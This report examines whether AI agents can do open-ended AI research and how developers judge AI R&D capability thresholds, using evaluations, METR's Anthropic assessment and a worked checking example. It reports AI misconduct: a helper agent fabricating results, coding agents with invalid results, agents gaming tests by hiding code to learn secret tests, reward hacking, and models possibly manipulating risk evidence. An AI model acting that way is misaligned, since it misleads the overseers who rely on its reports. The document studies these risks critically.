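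*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used human graders instead of an automatic score. In its *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote that paper grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders know the question better than ordinary peer reviewers would. One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives a different kind of data from what it expects.

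Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model usage, plus GPUs and full web access. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own early ideas.

The agents also did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU machines without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

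The failures were in judgement. The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in most of the same ways, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

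Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. A helper agent invented or misrepresented a result on five occasions, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. By contrast, an earlier study cited in *Into the Unknown* (2026) found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of coding-agent tasks. Newer models and the double-checking probably explain part of the difference. It may also matter that Kirgis's agents had no metric to improve, while Epoch's agents did, but this is only a guess because there were so few runs.

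Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they published the reviews so that others can disagree. The agents' own AI reviewer had also rejected both papers, though more gently.

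Evaluations from November 2026 covered more tasks and newer models. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

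Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ widely on open-ended work.

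### Why agents do better when answers are checkable

Training is part of the reason, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. A computer can assign one in seconds when code runs or a proof compiles, but the value of a chosen research question may take months to show. Epoch AI analyzed several measures of AI progress and found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy.

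A checkable answer also helps while the agent is working, because the agent can spend extra time and money trying many variations and keep the one that scores best. The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of time and money left, but no reliable way to tell whether another experiment would improve the paper.

Some of the gap comes from which human work the models are compared with. METR's time horizons compare models with people who do a set task in hours or days. Epoch's and Kirgis's studies compare them with research that took a team months, and Epoch's used a method that had already proved successful. If METR's human testers had six days to invent a training method, most would probably fail too.

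AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score for open-ended work. In the shadow evaluations, they identified most of the faults that the human experts later raised. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that models judge research better than they produce it. A developer could then train a model to satisfy such a reviewer. But METR pointed out in a 2025 post that a model rewarded by a judge may learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wants. It's also unclear how good the reviewers are. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. A fairer test would give the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak papers written by people and see whether they can tell them apart.

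## Using research results to judge an AI R&amp;D capability threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its own safety policy. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". No single kernel, proof or AI-written paper settled the matter. Such results can still inform these decisions, but how much they should count depends on what the threshold measures.

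### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The table gives Google DeepMind's two levels in the company's September 2025 wording.

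| Developer and level | What counts as reaching it | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strong security, and no release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model can do AI research without people. The signs are a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has defined them |
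| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of AI | Security projects, logging, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
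| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Two years of normal progress would therefore be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling.

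Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that would stop most attacks by leading state hackers, but it won't commit to this on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused and the others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the goals in a public roadmap, and Anthropic says that those goals are not hard commitments.

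All three companies judge for themselves whether they have reached a level. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, likewise finds that the framework depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

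### How Anthropic reached its decision

Anthropic's assessment changed between July and November. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In August it still considered the threshold unmet, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident. In September it rated the AI R&D risk from Claude Mythos 5.1 as low. By 2 November it was warning in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later it put Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in that model's system card, and the next day it declared the threshold met. The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the declaration covers the pace Anthropic expects of its research as a whole.

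Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause goes beyond the measures Anthropic had planned for this threshold.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report relied on private research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR found that this evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. For Mythos 5.1, METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks,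 a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own, including one open-ended research task.

METR then studied Anthropic much more closely. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Using an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

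An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

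This record contains no evidence that any developer relied on Sakana's kernel speedups or OpenAI's Erdős posts when it judged a threshold. Those cases are relevant to thresholds by analogy, because they show how a research result can mislead the people who interpret it.

### Why an announcement should count for little

How far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

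new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a company's agent has found a real improvement. The company would announce a real improvement 90% of the time. It would also announce a false one 60% of the time, because a fault in its harness would make the result look real. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance to 27%. If an independent team then reproduces the result, which might happen 80% of the time for a real improvement and 4% of the time for a false one, the chance rises to 88%.

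These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company's honesty does little to prevent false claims. An honest company with a faulty test will announce false results as readily as true ones. Sakana, for example, seems to have believed the speedups it reported.

Outsiders often can't reproduce the results that matter most for a threshold, because these come from private models. Anthropic runs the same optimisation task on each new model, and the best speedup rose from 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. A skilled person reaches about 4x in four to eight hours. The rise may be real, but 52x is close to the speedup measured on KernelBench from avoiding a wasteful matrix multiplication, and readers who can't see the task can't tell whether this gain is of the same kind.

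METR's visit to Anthropic is a partial substitute for reproduction, since outsiders saw the data even if the public didn't. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the forecasts for future models, on which the November decision partly depends. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of those forecasts, which is much better than trusting the developer alone but not as good as being able to check them.

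Press reports can also drop qualifications, as Weil's post dropped the words "listed as open". METR estimated that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, and added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarized the story by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

It makes sense to wait for a surprising result to be confirmed before believing it or making expensive decisions based on it, but not before taking precautions that require little effort. For example, a developer can bring its next round of tests forward the same day it hears of the result.

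### What a withdrawn claim says about ability

When a claim is retracted, it makes sense to return to the estimate one held before hearing it. Many people instead treat the retraction as proof that the ability doesn't exist. That would have been a bad mistake after the Erdős retraction, because an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture seven months later.

OpenAI's withdrawal provided almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 could prove new theorems, because the prompts had asked only for published solutions. In Sakana's case, however, outsiders ran one of the suspect kernels and found it slower than the baseline, which is direct evidence of how well the system wrote that kernel in February 2025.

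Even direct evidence of failure goes out of date. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that public models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. A failed test from early 2025 is therefore useful history, but it is very little evidence of what a model from late 2026 can do.

A withdrawal should lower trust in whoever made the announcement. If a company has published false results before, its next announcement is more likely to be false, so it is weaker evidence of what the company's models can do. But the withdrawal doesn't settle whether they have the claimed capability. The later proofs also don't make Weil's post true, so citing them doesn't excuse it.

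### From a faster part to faster research

A kernel is a small part of training a model, and training is only part of AI research. If an operation takes up a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

A 100x speedup on an operation that takes 10% of training time makes training 1.11 times faster. A 2x speedup on operations that take half the time makes it 1.33 times faster. So even if Sakana's largest figures had been correct, we could have concluded little about training speed without measuring how much of a real model's training time those operations take.

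The same reasoning applies to research staff. If a researcher spends half the working week writing code, then generating that code instantly can at most double their output. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress.

However, the data don't fit a strict bottleneck well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, and his readers noticed that if coding had been half the work and the other half had been a fixed limit, useful code output could at most have doubled. Either engineers have found ways to substitute quickly written code for other work, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the extra code isn't worth much. Anthropic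 concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa still considers a large gain plausible, but says some of his colleagues disagree.

METR also looked for such limits and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), observed no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR's observation does not prove that no bottleneck exists, since one may appear only after the work around it speeds up, as happened with human code review at Anthropic.

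Proving theorems is even less like AI research than writing kernels is. A disproof of a famous conjecture is good evidence that a model can sustain a long, original argument, which some AI research requires. But it is little evidence of whether the model can choose a promising experiment or abandon a bad one, which is where the agents in this year's evaluations of open-ended research mostly failed.

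### When a system games its own tests

A run in which an agent cheats does not show that the agent can do research, but it can still be important evidence about risk. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems with wide access and enough skill at subterfuge to sabotage the company's work. A model that hides code in its submissions to learn the secret tests has shown some of that skill, whatever its score.

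Some of this behaviour is harmless in itself. NIST's distinction between an accidental exploit and a broken rule matters here, and the kernel that didn't write its output may have been a plain bug. Companies also employ people who often game their targets, but they have auditors, and those employees work at human speed. An agent can run hundreds of experiments in a week. Each could exploit a faulty measurement, and the next may build on its false result.

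This weakens the case for unsupervised research. People have to check the agent's work, so the saving in labour is smaller than it looks, and without those checks the company's measurements of its own progress may be wrong. Anthropic considers a worse case in its recommendations for the industry, warning that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, reviewers must consider that the systems may have manipulated the key evidence.

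Frequent cheating may therefore keep a model below a threshold that requires it to replace researchers, because nobody can let it work unsupervised. The cheating is still a concern, so an evaluator should give the run no credit toward the research score and also record the cheating in the assessment of misalignment.

### Declaring a threshold too early or too late

If a developer wrongly declares that a threshold has been crossed, it spends money and researchers' time on safeguards it doesn't need yet, and it may lose ground to less careful competitors. Missing a real crossing leaves a capable system underprotected. False announcements make such a miss more likely, because people come to expect the next report to be false too.

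Let p be the chance that the developer has crossed the threshold, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Acting is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If the harm from a miss, M, is ten times the harm from a false alarm, C, the developer should act once p exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Nobody can measure M for a catastrophe, and Anthropic's argument about competitors amounts to a claim that C is larger than it looks. Still, few people would consider the two harms equal, and if a miss is worse, the developer should act before the evidence is conclusive. METR's estimate was close enough to 2 that p was well above 9% before Anthropic's declaration.

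OpenAI reasoned this way about a different risk in 2026. After tests of a new model, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, and treated that as reason enough to inform the public. Anthropic's wording similarly lets it act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. The benchmark scores that would confirm the doubling arrive only after the research that produced them.

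A *safety margin* is the gap between a capability threshold and the lower level that triggers an alarm. It has to cover the growth between tests and the error in each test. For example, if a developer measures ability by METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months, and each measurement could be too low by a factor of two, the alarm should be set at half the threshold to cover the error, then halved again for every 3.6 months between tests.

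| Time between tests | Growth in that time | Margin needed, including error | Where to set the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8x | 3.6x | 28% of the dangerous level |
| 6 months | 3.2x | 6.3x | 16% of the dangerous level |

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, which means fewer false alarms. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its early-warning tests this way and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. Anthropic has considered adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, each with lighter safeguards.

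Running more tests also reduces the chance of missing a real ability, provided the tests fail for different reasons. If each test has a 30% chance of missing it, two independent tests will both miss it 9% of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7% of the time. Three runs of one harness don't reduce the chance in this way, because the same flaw affects all of them. If the agent failed because it had too little money or a poor prompt, it will keep failing until someone changes that. The developer needs different tasks, and preferably different testers.

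### Two readings of the evidence in November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that full automation is close. From METR's findings, they estimate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (80% of a doubling, taken as 2 to the power 0.8, is 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speedup this large by November a chance of under 4%.

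All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its whole human research staff than its AI. Even if progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, one of their simple models gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its R&D it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they add the effect of further automation, the median date moves up to February 2027.

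Several of these methods take METR's report or Anthropic's own figures as inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If the 1.9x estimate is wrong, much of the forecast would change too. METR got only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent improvement look steeper than it was.

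A 4% surprise can also mean that the measurement is wrong. When a forecast and an uncertain measurement disagree, the usual response is to settle on something between them, but Lifland and colleagues mostly discard the forecast, and they admit that they don't know why their model failed. The group's record is weak evidence in the same direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

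Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view on the same day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't accept that this must end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to change much more slowly than the models.

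The best evidence for their view is that METR's doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. A benchmark index can rise quickly while AI's ability to choose a research question barely improves, and this year's shadow evaluations found that difference. On this view, AI will speed up the parts of research that a computer can score, and human judgement will then limit the rest. The evaluations aren't independent support, because Kapoor also worked on them, and they covered only two research questions.

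The gap may matter less for AI research than for most other work, because much of the field consists of raising a score, and a company with enough chips can replace some judgement with brute-force search. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is evidence for that. But Epoch AI found that well-funded agents couldn't match one recent human training method, even when they had probably read about it.

The two groups disagree far more about 2027 than about the threshold. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and his co-authors can still accept that Anthropic has met its own definition, which requires a faster pace and doesn't mention superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues seem too confident in their dates, given how much depends on one estimate with a wide range. But that estimate was uncertain enough, and close enough to the threshold, to justify putting the safeguards in place. Regularly repeating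 the open-ended evaluations with new models is most likely to show which view is right. If the grades rise as quickly as the benchmark scores, the chasm is closing.

### A worked example: 30% cheaper training

Suppose a developer announces that its research agent has cut the compute needed to train a language model by 30%. The model has 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learns from 20 billion tokens (fragments of text). The old recipe took 80 GPU-hours on H100 chips to reach a certain quality, and the agent's recipe takes 56. A reviewer could check the claim as follows.

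1. *Is the measurement sound?* Training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the minimum here is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers this takes about 34 GPU-hours. A time of 56 is possible, whereas 25 would mean that the agent had skipped work or changed the task. The reviewer then trains the model again from scratch, reads the time from the cluster's own records and scores the result on text the agent has never seen. This would expose an agent that loaded a finished model, trained on the test text or altered the scoring code. Good evidence is a second team getting about 56 hours at the same quality.

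2. *Does it survive a stricter test?* The agent tuned its recipe for weeks, and perhaps nobody had tuned the old one. The reviewer gives the old recipe the same amount of tuning, and its cost falls from 80 hours to 64. The saving is now 8 hours out of 64, or 12.5%. Good evidence is a saving that holds over several random seeds and at several model sizes, because developers care about models far larger than this one.

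3. *Is it new?* The reviewer looks for the technique under other names, asks a language model in a fresh session whether it is known, and asks specialists which step appears in no earlier paper. An old technique saves just as much money. But if the staff would have adopted it next month anyway, the agent has brought progress forward by a month and no more.

4. *Does the report match the logs?* The reviewer counts every experiment, including those the write-up leaves out, and checks whether the agent chose its recipe by looking at the test score. The cost of the search belongs in the report too. If the agent used 4,000 GPU-hours to find a recipe that saves 8 per run, the developer needs 500 runs of this size to break even, or one run 500 times as expensive if the saving holds at that scale.

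5. *What happened in the other runs?* The developer started the agent 20 times. Four runs found a real saving, six cheated and ten found nothing. The success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 29% if the developer leaves them out and 50% if they count as successes. The reviewer asks for all three figures and for a rerun of the six with the loophole closed. A description of how the agent cheated goes to the people who assess misalignment.

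6. *How much did people do?* Someone chose the problem, wrote the first prompt and perhaps stopped the agent when it went astray. The developer should list each of these interventions. The best evidence is another success on a problem that an outsider picked, with nobody stepping in.

7. *What does it mean for the threshold?* In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. A 30% cut in cost is a gain of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43x, and ln 1.43 ÷ ln 9 = 0.16, so it is worth about two months of normal progress. To double the pace, agents would have to find about six such savings a year beyond what people would have found, and the savings would have to add to one another. The corrected saving of 12.5% is worth about three weeks, and it would take sixteen or seventeen of those.

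If the claim passes the first six steps, the developer has a useful new recipe and evidence that an agent can do one piece of AI research. This doesn't show that the agent has crossed a threshold, but it is a good reason to run the threshold tests now instead of next quarter and to start counting how often such savings occur.
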